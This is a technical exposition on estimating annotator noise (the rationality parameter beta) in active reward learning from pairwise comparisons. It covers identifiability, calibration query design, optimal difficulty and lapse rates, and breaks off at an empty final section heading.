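# Query designs for estimating annotator noise in active reward learning

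## Learning a reward from comparisons by imperfect annotators

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from their judgments or behaviour. It stores the result as a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour a number, higher for better. Engineers then train a robot or a language model to score well on that function. People are poor at supplying the numbers directly because they have no fixed scale for, say, rating a robot's path out of ten. They can usually pick the better of two paths, however, so much reward learning uses pairwise comparisons, which are queries where an annotator sees two options and says which is better.

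The best-known use of reward learning from comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to tune chatbots to human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on the answers of many language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer. Developers fit a reward model to many such choices, then use it to train the chatbot further.

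Annotators also get comparisons wrong. They hurry, misread, lack the background, or click at random because they are paid per click. The learner (the program that fits the reward) has to weight each answer by how reliable it is likely to be, which requires a model of how people err.

### The logistic choice model

Call the options A and B, and let Δ be the reward difference, the true reward of A minus that of B. The usual model gives the probability that an annotator picks A as

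P(A over B) = σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to values close to 1, and large negative numbers to values close to 0. The parameter β describes how consistent the annotator is. Many papers call it rationality, and its inverse, 1/β, is the annotator's temperature.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models an annotator who perceives each option's worth with a random error and picks whichever option looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of scale τ, the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, and the annotator picks A with probability σ(Δ/τ). Under this model, the temperature τ is the size of the annotator's perceptual error, measured in units of reward.

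The table gives the error rates when A is the better option.

| βΔ | Picks the better option | Errs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 8% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.25% |

Under this model, an annotator's error rate depends on how far apart the options are. An annotator with β = 1 errs on 38% of comparisons when the options are half a unit apart and on about one in 400 when they are six units apart. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) think the model probably works as well as it does because people make more mistakes when the options are close.

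At β = 0 the reward difference has no effect, so every answer is a coin toss and carries no information about the reward. As β grows, errors become limited to comparisons between options with nearly equal rewards. β can also be negative. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) let β range from −1 to 1, with a random spammer at 0 and an adversarial worker at −1. Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), a worker at −1 picks the worse option exactly as often as a worker at 1 picks the better one. Someone who had mixed up the two answer buttons would produce the same pattern without malice. A learner that knows the sign of β can flip such a worker's answers without losing any information.

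Values of β are not comparable from paper to paper. Shejole and colleagues describe an annotator with β = 1 as perfect, but under their own formula this annotator errs 27% of the time when the rewards differ by one unit. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* by Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), only an infinite β removes all error. A value of β means little until the units of reward are fixed, because the formula depends only on the product βΔ.

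### One β for everyone

Models of several annotators differ in how many consistency parameters they allow. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) describes three models, each including the one before as a special case. The simplest gives all annotators the same choice probabilities. The next gives each annotator j a separate parameter β_j, so that the probability becomes σ(β_j Δ). The most general lets each annotator's β vary by subject, because someone may judge answers about law well and answers about music badly.

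The most common practice is the simplest of these, setting β = 1. Ghosal and colleagues found in 2022 that earlier work mostly either left β out of the formula, which implicitly sets it to 1, or fixed it at some rule-of-thumb value. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still describes using one fixed constant for every annotator as typical. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* sets the temperature to 1 "for simplicity". *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) assumes each annotator's β is known, sets it to 1, and covers the unknown case in an appendix.

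Setting β = 1 for a single annotator is little more than a choice of units, but setting it for a crowd assumes that everyone errs equally often on the same comparison. Freedman and colleagues point out that three influential language-model papers from 2020 to 2022 assumed a single annotator model while reporting that their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

Even experts disagree at rates in that range. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, with at least three people judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair chose the same report 71.4% of the time, so they disagreed about 29% of the time.

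Suppose that all the pairs were equally hard and all the experts equally consistent, each picking the better report with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this equal to 0.714 gives p ≈ 0.83, or βΔ ≈ 1.6 under the model. A raw disagreement rate is still a poor estimate of any expert's β, because it determines only the product βΔ. Careless experts on clear-cut pairs would produce the same 29% disagreement as careful experts on close ones. Lv and colleagues had made the pairs close on purpose, keeping only the two best candidate reports for each question. Taste may also play a part, since their experts agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

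### Active learning as a loop

Collecting human answers costs money and tests annotators' patience, so an active learner chooses its questions, either one at a time or in small batches. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* by Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) describes a typical version. A robot's reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of its trajectory, such as speed or distance from obstacles, and the learner has to find the weights, w.

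1. It holds a belief: a probability distribution over the possible weights, which in practice means a large sample of weight vectors.
2. It gives each candidate comparison a score, by a rule known as the acquisition function, and selects the comparison with the highest score.
3. The annotator answers.
4. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each weight vector by the probability of that answer under those weights, and rescaling so that the total is 1.

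Then the loop starts again. Planning the best whole sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so learners settle for the best next one.

β enters the loop at step 4. Take a learner with just two hypotheses: either A is better by one unit or B is, and it thinks them equally likely. The annotator picks A. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of A by e^β, and the new probability that A is better is σ(β), which can be read off the table. An assumed β of 0.5 moves the belief from 50% to 62%, an assumed β of 1 moves it to 73%, and an assumed β of 6 all but closes the matter. The annotator did the same thing in each case. Ghosal and colleagues prove the general point, that a learner grows more confident after an answer the higher the β it assumes, which is dangerous when the answer was a mistake.

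Large language model pipelines rarely maintain a full probability distribution over rewards, but β similarly sets the weight of each comparison. Horter and colleagues lower β for answers that a second language model classifies as likely to reflect a cognitive bias, so that those answers have less influence on the reward model.

### Scoring a query

β also enters at step 2, and here its effect is less obvious. The most common principled score is mutual information, the amount by which the learner expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. Uncertainty here means entropy, H, which comes to one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. For a query q with answer y,

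I(w; y | q) = H(y | q) − E_w[ H(y | q, w) ].

The first term measures the learner's uncertainty about the annotator's answer. The second measures the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the weights were known, which is due to the annotator's own noise. A good query has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the annotator can give with confidence.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) showed why the second term matters. Volume removal, an older method, selects the query expected to rule out the most hypotheses. A household robot using it to learn how fast to reach for a plate might ask its owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. That query splits the hypotheses neatly, but nobody can answer it. The volume-removal score even reaches its maximum when the two options are identical, whereas mutual information gives identical options a score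 of zero, the lowest possible.

The annotator's noise depends on β, so the ranking of queries does too. Suppose the options in one query differ in reward by three units, and the learner is already 90% sure which is better. In a second query they differ by half a unit, and the learner has no idea which is better. With β = 1, the first query is expected to yield 0.30 bits of information and the second only 0.04, because an annotator that noisy can barely distinguish options half a unit apart. With β = 6, the first yields 0.47 bits and the second 0.72, so changing only the assumed β reverses the order. In experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, different values of β likewise led the active learner to markedly different queries.

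The main alternative comes from the statistics of experimental design. After a number of answers the learner has a best estimate of the weights, surrounded by a region of values that the data have not excluded, roughly an ellipsoid. A D-optimal design is the set of comparisons that makes the volume of this ellipsoid as small as possible. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, trace the idea to work by Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1960. In the logistic model it amounts to choosing comparisons that maximise

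log det Σ_q β² p_q (1 − p_q) ψ_q ψ_qᵀ,

where ψ_q is the difference between the two options' features, p_q = σ(βΔ_q) is the chance that the annotator picks the first option, and the determinant, det, measures how much information has built up across all directions at once. Each term of the sum is the Fisher information of one answer, a measure of how sharply that answer narrows the estimate. In their survey, Liu and colleagues write the term for β = 1; a general β brings in the factor β².

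Comparing identical options gives no information, because ψ = 0. Comparisons with a nearly certain outcome give very little, because p(1 − p) is about 0.0025 at βΔ = 6, compared with 0.25 for a toss-up. Raising β increases the factor β² but also pushes p towards 0 or 1, so a comparison that is informative from a noisy annotator can be nearly uninformative from a consistent one. The same formula can rank annotators as well as comparisons, and the 2024 algorithm of Liu and colleagues chooses the two together.

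Zhao and Jun object that D-optimality misdirects questions by reducing uncertainty everywhere, including about pairs where the learner already knows which option is better and is unsure only by how much. They argue that if the goal is only to rank every pair correctly, the questions should go to near-ties. This conflicts less than it seems to with the advice to ask easy questions, because on both views the learner gains nothing from a pair that is a near-tie under every hypothesis. Zhao and Jun want to ask about pairs whose order is still open, which is worthwhile if the goal is a complete ranking, even though each answer is noisy and the learner may need many answers, depending on β.

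### Queries that measure the annotator

Every score above requires a known β. A learner that must estimate β needs calibration queries, which it asks mainly to learn about the annotator and only secondarily, if at all, about the reward.

A repeated query gives the same annotator the same comparison again. Changed answers reveal noise even when no one knows which option is better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same side 68.0% of the time. A gold question is one whose better option is known in advance. Shejole and colleagues describe testing workers on a set of these as the default on many crowdsourcing platforms. An anchor comparison also fixes the size of the reward difference, by prior knowledge or by convention. Deliberately easy questions have a reward gap so wide that an attentive annotator should almost never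 choose the wrong option, which makes them useful for detecting inattentive ones. Shared comparisons give the same pair to several annotators, and the pattern of agreement shows which annotators are noisier than others.

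## Why ordinary comparisons do not fix an annotator's temperature

The 29% disagreement between experts comparing research reports determined only the product βΔ, not β. The same limit applies to any set of ordinary comparisons, however large.

### The proof

Multiply every reward by a number c and divide every annotator's β by c. Each reward difference becomes cΔ, and

σ((β/c) × cΔ) = σ(βΔ).

Every answer keeps the same probability, so the likelihood (the probability of the whole dataset under the model) doesn't change either. For example, with c = 2, doubling every reward and halving every β has no observable effect.

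*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the same equivalence in terms of temperature. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every reward difference between options. Either change halves βΔ, which takes the square root of the odds, so an annotator who was right about a pair 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1) becomes right 75% of the time (3 to 1). *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) describes the same ambiguity in inferring players' payoffs from their moves. A highly rational player in a low-stakes game behaves just like an irrational player in a high-stakes one.

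The Fisher information gives another way to see it. For one comparison with β and Δ both unknown, and p = σ(βΔ), the information is the matrix

p(1 − p) × [ Δ², βΔ ; βΔ, β² ],

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its determinant is proportional to Δ²β² − (βΔ)², which is zero, so the matrix is singular. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, showed that under mild conditions a model's parameters are locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is nonsingular. A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it.

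A single yes-or-no answer can hardly determine two numbers, so the matrix for one comparison is singular. Adding more comparisons does not help. With a hundred pairs, the unknowns are β and a hundred reward differences. Multiplying β by any positive constant and dividing all hundred differences by the same constant leaves every answer's probability unchanged, so the combined matrix is also singular, whichever pairs the learner chose.

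### What the answers do determine

With one annotator and no fixed unit of reward, no set of comparisons identifies β. Repeating one query a thousand times would measure βΔ for that pair very precisely but would not determine β. Choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help either, because those answers also depend only on the products βΔ. The answers do determine the ratios between reward gaps. If the annotator picks A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time, βΔ is about 1 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the second gap is about twice as large as the first, whatever β is.

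When several annotators share one reward, their comparisons determine the ratios between their β values. Suppose one annotator picks A over B 73% of the time and another picks A 88% of the time. Δ is the same for both, so it cancels, and the second annotator's β is twice the first's. In general, the ratio of two annotators' β is the ratio of their log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), on any shared comparison that is not a tie. Freedman and colleagues prove a version of this. Estimates from the same pair are all on one scale, and if Δ for that pair is known, each β can be calculated. They tested the method in simulation on two annotators with β of 0.01 and 1, rescaling so that the larger estimate was 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. That is accurate enough to distinguish a near-random annotator from a fairly consistent one, but not to rank two similar ones.

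The workshop paper *Relatively Rational* also estimates these ratios from ordinary choices, without extra calibration data. Such methods depend on the annotators sharing a reward, which is a strong assumption where tastes differ.

Estimating β itself, and not just a ratio, requires fixing the unit of reward by convention. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which measures how closely language models' choices follow expected utility, sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. Shejole and colleagues shift the rewards to average zero and rescale them to a root-mean-square of 1 after each round of fitting, adjusting every β to compensate. A third option is to define the reward gap in an anchor comparison as one unit.

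These conventions give different numbers for the same person. For example, an annotator's β times the reward might be −3, −1, 1 and 3 for four options, and 9 for a much better fifth option that is then added.

| Convention | β with four options | β with five options |
|---|---|---|
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Average 0, root-mean-square 1 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Gap between the two worst options is 1 | 2 | 2 |

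Adding the fifth option doubled β under one convention and nearly doubled it under another, even though the annotator did not change. A convention that depends on the pool of options makes β hard to compare across datasets. An anchor pair avoids this problem if both datasets include it.

Even a single study can use utility units inconsistently. In a case study on vaccine trials, Freedman and colleagues treat three kinds of COVID-19 test as annotators. They use the utility gap between a healthy patient and an infected one to convert each test's accuracy into a β, and get 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. If that gap is one unit, these values match accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%, which are believable. But the utilities in the case study run from 0.5 to 8, and over a gap of 7.5 units a β of 2.54 implies that a PCR test errs less than once in 100 million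 tries, so the simulated tests were probably far more reliable than the real ones.

A Bayesian learner's prior on the size of the rewards can also fix the unit unintentionally. Suppose each of 100 reward weights has an independent standard normal prior. The length of the weight vector is then almost certainly close to 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Even with an uninformative prior on the scale of β, the learner will end up with an estimate of β that looks accurate to about 7%. All of that apparent accuracy comes from the prior on the weights, since the data determine only the product of β and the vector's length. With a looser prior on the weights, β would stay uncertain however many answers the annotator gave.

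### Direction and length

The picture is clearest when the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the robot example. If ψ is the difference between two options' features, then Δ = w·ψ, and the annotator picks the first option with probability σ(θ·ψ), where

θ = βw.

The comparisons determine the vector θ if they cover all the features. Its direction gives the relative importance of the features, which is the reward up to scale. If w has length one by convention, the length of θ is β. Annotators who share a reward have vectors that differ only in length, so the learner can find the ratios of their β values even if no two of them saw the same pair.

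Many methods need only the direction of the weight vector. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) treats each weight vector as a point on the unit sphere, and each answer rules out half of the sphere. This works for annotators who never err, but it does not include β. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) assumes only that weight vectors have length at most one. Under this bound, the length of θ gives only a lower limit on β.

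Virk and colleagues examine the effect of assuming the wrong length for the vector of payoff weights. Their method first estimates the ratio of the weights to the temperature, then uses the assumed length to separate the two. If the assumed length is twice the true one, the estimated temperature doubles, but the estimated direction of the weights stays the same. In their simulations, the error in the direction stayed low as the assumed length ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it.

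Comparisons differ greatly in how much they reveal about the direction of θ and about its length. If w has length one, ψ splits into a part along w, of size Δ, and a part perpendicular to w, of size s. One answer carries p(1 − p)Δ² of information about the length of θ, and p(1 − p)β²s² about a small rotation of θ towards the perpendicular part. At an exact tie, Δ = 0, so the answer carries no information about the length, because careful and careless annotators both split evenly. A tie is ideal for learning the direction, because a slight rotation of θ would make one option better. An active learner that follows Zhao and Jun's advice and concentrates on near-ties will therefore refine its reward while learning very little about its annotator's temperature.

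Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, give the rates for n comparisons with random, normally distributed feature differences and d features. With β at least 1, the best achievable errors are of order

direction: √(d / (nβ)), length: √(β³ / n).

A rough count explains both errors. When β is large, only about one in β random comparisons is close enough to leave the outcome in doubt, and Δ is about 1/β in those comparisons. Each such answer carries information of order β² about the direction but only 1/β² about the length. The n/β useful answers therefore provide total information of order nβ about the direction and n/β³ about the length. The errors are the inverse square roots of these totals, with an added dependence on d for the direction because it has many components.

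Doubling β halves the number of comparisons needed to find the reward's direction, but it multiplies the number needed to estimate β by eight for the same absolute accuracy, or by two for the same percentage accuracy. Chen and Mazumdar also prove that the limit on estimating β holds even for a learner that already knows the direction exactly, so a consistent annotator's β is hard to measure with random comparisons even when the reward is known up to scale.

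Fitting everything at once adds a bias. Chen and Mazumdar find that maximum likelihood, the standard method, tends to overestimate the length by an amount of order β²d/n. They derive the size of the bias for very large datasets and confirm it in simulations of smaller ones. For 50 features, 1,000 comparisons and a true β of 2, their formula gives an overestimate of about 0.2, or 10%. The bias arises because a model with many weights can fit some of the annotator's errors as if they were real preferences, which makes the annotator look more consistent than they are. Chen and Mazumdar's estimator corrects for this.

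A more consistent annotator (higher β) makes the direction easier to learn, but only up to a point. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, calculated how many random comparisons a learner needs to find the direction to within an error ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number is about d/(β²ε²) for β below 1, d/(βε²) for β between 1 and 1/ε, and d/ε for larger β. For ε = 0.1, raising β from 1 to 10 cuts the number tenfold, and raising it further has no effect.

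The length of θ cannot be estimated if the annotator is perfectly consistent. As *Finite-Sample Performance of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression with Gaussian Design* (2026) points out, such an annotator's answers reveal only which side of a boundary each comparison falls on. The same problem arises with a real annotator if some weight vector explains every answer so far. The likelihood then keeps rising as θ grows longer, so β has no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

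### When the absolute scale matters

A learner that only has to choose between options usually doesn't need the absolute scale. Freedman and colleagues imagine a system that recommends conferences to a student who values three kinds of paper at 8, 5 and 1. At one conference, 80% of the papers are the first kind and 20% are the third, for an average value of 6.6. At another, 20% are the first kind and 80% are the second, for an average of 5.6. If the student valued the first kind at 6 instead of 8, the second conference would have the higher average, 5.2 to 5.0, so the relative sizes of the gaps matter. But doubling all three values doubles both averages and doesn't change the recommendation.

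The same goes for predicting an annotator's next answer or scoring the next query. Both depend on θ, so a learner that keeps its belief over θ never has to split θ. β mattered in the earlier two-query example because the calculation held the gaps at three units and half a unit while β changed, which assumed a size for the reward.

In practice, learners often make this assumption through a prior. *MORAL* (2022) learns several reward functions from demonstrations, then asks people for comparisons to decide how to weight them. The prior bounds the weights but not the scale of the reward functions. If that scale is very large, the model treats the annotator as almost never wrong, and a single answer can rule out a large share of the possible weights. *MORAL* prevents this by dividing each reward function by the total reward that a policy trained on it earns.

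Language-model training brings in the absolute scale in a different way. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the usual objective, which is the learned reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Call the strength of the penalty κ. If developers fit the reward with β set to 1 when the annotators' true value is β, the learned reward comes out as βr, where r is the true reward. Training then maximises

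β × (average r) − κ × (drift),

which has the same solution as using the true reward with a penalty of κ/β. Annotators who are half as consistent double the effective penalty, and the trained model stays closer to the original for no good reason. In practice developers normalise the reward model's outputs, which cancels β. It also ties the unit of reward to whatever answers they normalised over, like the conventions in the table that changed when the fifth option arrived.

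### The same confusion in choice modelling

Economists and marketing researchers ran into the same problem with logistic choice models, which they have used for decades to estimate, for example, how much travellers care about price and journey time. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned that few people in marketing recognised that the unit of utility in these models is inversely related to the variance of people's errors. Two groups with identical preferences will have different coefficients if one of them answers more erratically. Suppose the price coefficient is −1 in one survey and −0.5 in another. If every other coefficient has halved too, the second group may care just as much about price but have paid less attention.

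In terms of θ, the test Swait and Louviere proposed first checks whether two groups' vectors point in the same direction, allowing their lengths to differ, and only then whether the lengths are equal. A reward learner could run the same test on two annotators before interpreting the ratio of their vectors' lengths as a ratio of β.

Later work tried to separate noise from taste across a whole population. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* presents a model in which people differ both in their preferences and in an overall scale, and compares it with simpler models on ten datasets. Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the model cannot separate noise from taste, because someone who cares twice as much about everything is indistinguishable from someone who is twice as consistent. They attribute any better fit to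 more flexible distributions of θ across people rather than to detected differences in noise.

Their objection does not apply to models that tie the scale to a person's measured traits. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses such a model for reward learning, in which annotators share a reward and each annotator's scale is a function of their known characteristics. The paper interprets this scale as rationality or expertise, which is reasonable if the annotators want the same thing. Hess and Rose caution that even a scale based on measured traits can absorb differences in taste that the model leaves out.

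### Preferences and errors in general

The discussion so far has assumed the logistic model. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a learner can infer from behaviour without that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is any rule for turning a reward into behaviour, biases included. They show that even a learner that knows the behaviour perfectly cannot infer the reward without further assumptions, because for any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour.

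An annotator who always picks the longer of two answers may prefer long answers and choose correctly, prefer short answers and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and click on the longer one out of habit. More comparisons of the same kind cannot rule out any of these explanations.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only a few extra instructions, so an annotator who is always wrong is about as simple as one who is always right. The habit explanation is among the simplest of all, since it requires only a description of the behaviour. These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language, and nobody has defined "reasonable" precisely. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account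 of human bias would be much more complex than the degenerate explanations, but they offer this as a conjecture. Even without that conjecture, the reversal is a more serious problem than rescaling the reward, because it makes the worst option the best instead of preserving the order of the options.

The same reversal is possible in the logistic model, since the number c in the proof can be −1. This flips the sign of every reward and every β but leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. Shejole and colleagues allow negative β, and centring and rescaling the rewards does not rule out either of the two solutions. Choosing between them requires something more, such as an assumption that most annotators do better than chance.

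Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because they concern what counts as a good choice or a mistake, which observed behaviour alone cannot establish. The logistic model already makes a strong normative assumption, that errors become rarer as the gap between options grows, and this reduces the ambiguity from every possible reward to the single number c. A gold question then fixes the sign of c, but only because someone other than the annotator has decided which option is better. An anchor comparison also fixes the size of c, but only because someone other than the annotator has decided how much better one option is.

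## How difficult a calibration question should be

An anchor comparison has a known reward gap, so its answers carry information about β, and the size of the gap determines how much. Suppose a learner wants to tell an annotator with β = 1 from one with β = 1.5, and can give each of them 100 anchor comparisons. If the options are half a unit apart, the first annotator will make about 38 mistakes and the second about 32. Chance easily shifts either count by five, so the learner will rank the two in the wrong order about one time in five. If the options are six units apart, neither annotator is likely to make any mistakes. At 2.4 units, the expected counts are about eight and three. That difference is no larger than at half a unit, but chance now shifts the counts by only two or three, so the learner will rarely get the order wrong.

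### The information in one answer

Let y be 1 if the annotator picks the better option and 0 otherwise, with p = σ(βΔ). The log-likelihood of the answer is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to β simplifies to (y − p)Δ. Fisher information is the variance of that derivative. The variance of y is p(1 − p), so

information about β = Δ² p(1 − p).

This number changes with the unit of reward. Working with ln β avoids the problem, because a step of 0.1 in ln β is a change of about 10% in β whatever the unit. Writing x for βΔ,

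information about ln β = x² p(1 − p).

The factor x² is small near a tie, and p(1 − p) is small on trivial questions. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best point in between,

x tanh(x/2) = 2,

which has the solution x ≈ 2.40. There the annotator is right about 92% of the time, and one answer carries about 0.439 units of information.

| x = βΔ | Annotator is right | Information about ln β | Share of the maximum |
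|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 45% |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 100% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.283 | 64% |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.089 | 20% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.021 | 5% |

The number of questions needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the information in each. One answer at x = 2.4 gives as much information as about seven at x = 0.5 or five at x = 6. Any x between about 1.1 and 4.5, where the annotator is right 75% to 99% of the time, gives at least half the maximum information. Easy questions are good for measuring temperature only if they are moderately easy, so that the annotator still gets some wrong.

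Near-ties are still best for learning about the reward. If β is known and Δ is not, one answer provides β²p(1 − p) of information about Δ, which at x = 2.4 is 31% of its value at a tie.

All of this assumes that the learner knows the gap. If the true gap is 20% smaller than the learner assumes, the learner's estimate of β will be 20% too low, and asking more questions at the same gap will not correct the error.

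### Choosing a gap without knowing β

The best gap between the options is 2.4/β, so it depends on β, the number the learner wants to measure. The best gap is 4.8 units for an annotator with β = 0.5 and 0.3 units for one with β = 8.

A learner unsure of the annotator's consistency should pick the smaller gap, because a question that is too easy loses more information than one that is too hard. If the annotator is four times as consistent as the learner guessed, the question is far too easy and carries about 1% of the maximum information. If the annotator is only a quarter as consistent, the question still carries 19%. Information falls off roughly as x² towards ties but exponentially towards trivial questions.

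Using several gaps is safer than relying on any single one. The table compares two designs for an annotator whose β could be anywhere from 0.5 to 8. One uses a gap of 1.2 units for every question, which is ideal for β = 2. The other divides its questions equally among gaps of 0.3, 1.2 and 4.8 units.

| True β | Information per answer, one gap | Information per answer, three gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
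| 2 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.15 |

The three-gap design does much worse if the guess was right, but it keeps at least about a third of the maximum across the whole range. It requires several gaps whose relative sizes are known, which is feasible when the reward is a weighted sum of features. For example, if two robot trajectories differ only in speed, doubling that difference doubles the reward gap, whatever weight speed has. If the reward isn't linear in speed, the assumed ratio between the gaps is wrong, and so is the estimate of β.

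The alternative is to estimate β after each answer and set the next gap to 2.4 divided by the estimate. Psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, has used similar adaptive methods for decades. Its experiments measure a psychometric function, the curve that relates the strength of a stimulus to how often an observer answers correctly. The curve's threshold is the strength at which the observer reaches a chosen accuracy. Its slope, which corresponds to β, is the rate at which accuracy improves around the threshold.

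The traditional procedure fixes a set of difficulty levels in advance and shows each level many times. Smith-Kettlewell's *A Faster, More Reliable Way to Measure Visual Perception* describes this as simple but wasteful for measuring thresholds, since levels that are much too easy or too hard reveal little. The table of information values shows that both extremes are also uninformative for measuring slopes, although the most useful levels are easier than for thresholds.

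Kontsevich and Tyler published the psi method, the best-known adaptive method for measuring both threshold and slope, in 1999. It keeps a grid of possible thresholds and slopes, with a probability for each combination. It runs the same loop as an active reward learner, each time showing the stimulus that should leave the least entropy in the grid after the observer answers. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* compares the psi method with five other procedures.

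Estimating a slope takes far more trials than estimating a threshold, even when the trials are well placed. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* gives about 30 trials for a threshold and about 500 for a comparably accurate slope. Estimating an annotator's β should take somewhat fewer queries than that, because the midpoint of the curve is already known to be at a reward difference of zero, where the logistic model gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen. But psychophysicists can set the contrast of an image directly, whereas reward learners have to get the size of a reward gap from a convention or an earlier estimate.

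### Lapses of attention

Annotators also look away, misread the question or press the wrong button. They do this on trivial questions too, where the logistic model predicts almost no mistakes. The usual repair is a lapse rate, λ, the share of answers that the annotator gives at random however easy the question:

P(better option) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)σ(βΔ), for Δ > 0.

If annotators lapse on a fraction λ of questions and answer those at random, they still get half of them right, so their error rate levels off at λ/2 as questions get easier instead of falling to zero. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)*, for instance, assumes that observers lapse on 2% of trials, which caps their accuracy at 99%.

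A learner that leaves λ out of its model will attribute lapses to temperature. The table shows the effect for an annotator who lapses on 4% of questions, assuming the learner has enough answers to determine the error rate exactly.

| True x | Error rate | x inferred without lapses | β too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8% | 0.95 | 5% |
| 2.4 | 10.0% | 2.20 | 8% |
| 4 | 3.7% | 3.25 | 19% |
| 6 | 2.2% | 3.78 | 37% |
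| 8 | 2.0% | 3.88 | 52% |

At x = 6, the annotator would err 0.25% of the time without lapses but errs 2.2% of the time with them, so about nine in ten mistakes are lapses. The learner treats them all as misjudgments, so it estimates x at about 3.8 and β at 37% below its true value. Easier questions make the underestimate worse, because the error rate never drops below 2% and so the inferred x never rises above 3.9. At x = 2.4, only one mistake in five is a lapse, and the error in β is small.

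Lapses make trivial questions much less useful for measuring β, even if the learner knows the lapse rate λ exactly. Raising λ from 0 to 4% cuts the information about ln β at x = 6 from 0.089 to 0.009, because a mistake there is nearly always a lapse and gives little information about β. At x = 2.4 the information falls only from 0.44 to 0.34. The best difficulty shifts slightly towards harder questions, to x ≈ 2.15, where this annotator is right 88% of the time.

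Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, show how much a single lapse can distort a fit. Their observer sees six levels of a stimulus, about 50 times each, and makes no mistakes at the easiest level until the last trial, when the observer blinks and guesses wrong. A fit with no lapse term then gives a slope of 0.560, down from 1.045 one trial earlier. The logistic model has the same problem. It gives a mistake at x = 12 a probability of about six in a million, so one such mistake lowers the estimate of β enough to make the mistake plausible.

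They also ran simulations with seven arrangements of difficulty levels and various lapse rates. Ignoring lapses made the estimated slope up to 30% too low, with the largest bias in arrangements that included easy levels. Collecting more data narrowed the error bars without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the true value was frequently outside the 95% interval. But an arrangement weighted towards easy levels gave a more precise slope than one clustered around the threshold, so avoiding easy levels isn't the solution.

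Wichmann and Hill correct for this by estimating the lapse rate along with the threshold and slope, which brings the slope in the blink example back to 1.062. They define the lapse rate as the error rate on trivial questions (λ/2 in the formula above) and let it range from 0 to 6%, which allows random answers on up to 12% of trials. They treat anything higher as a sign that the observer needs encouragement or replacing. Fixing the rate at a small value such as 2% worked only if the true rate was within about one percentage point of that value, and even for a single experienced observer, the fitted rate ranged from 0 to 5%.

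### Separating lapses from temperature

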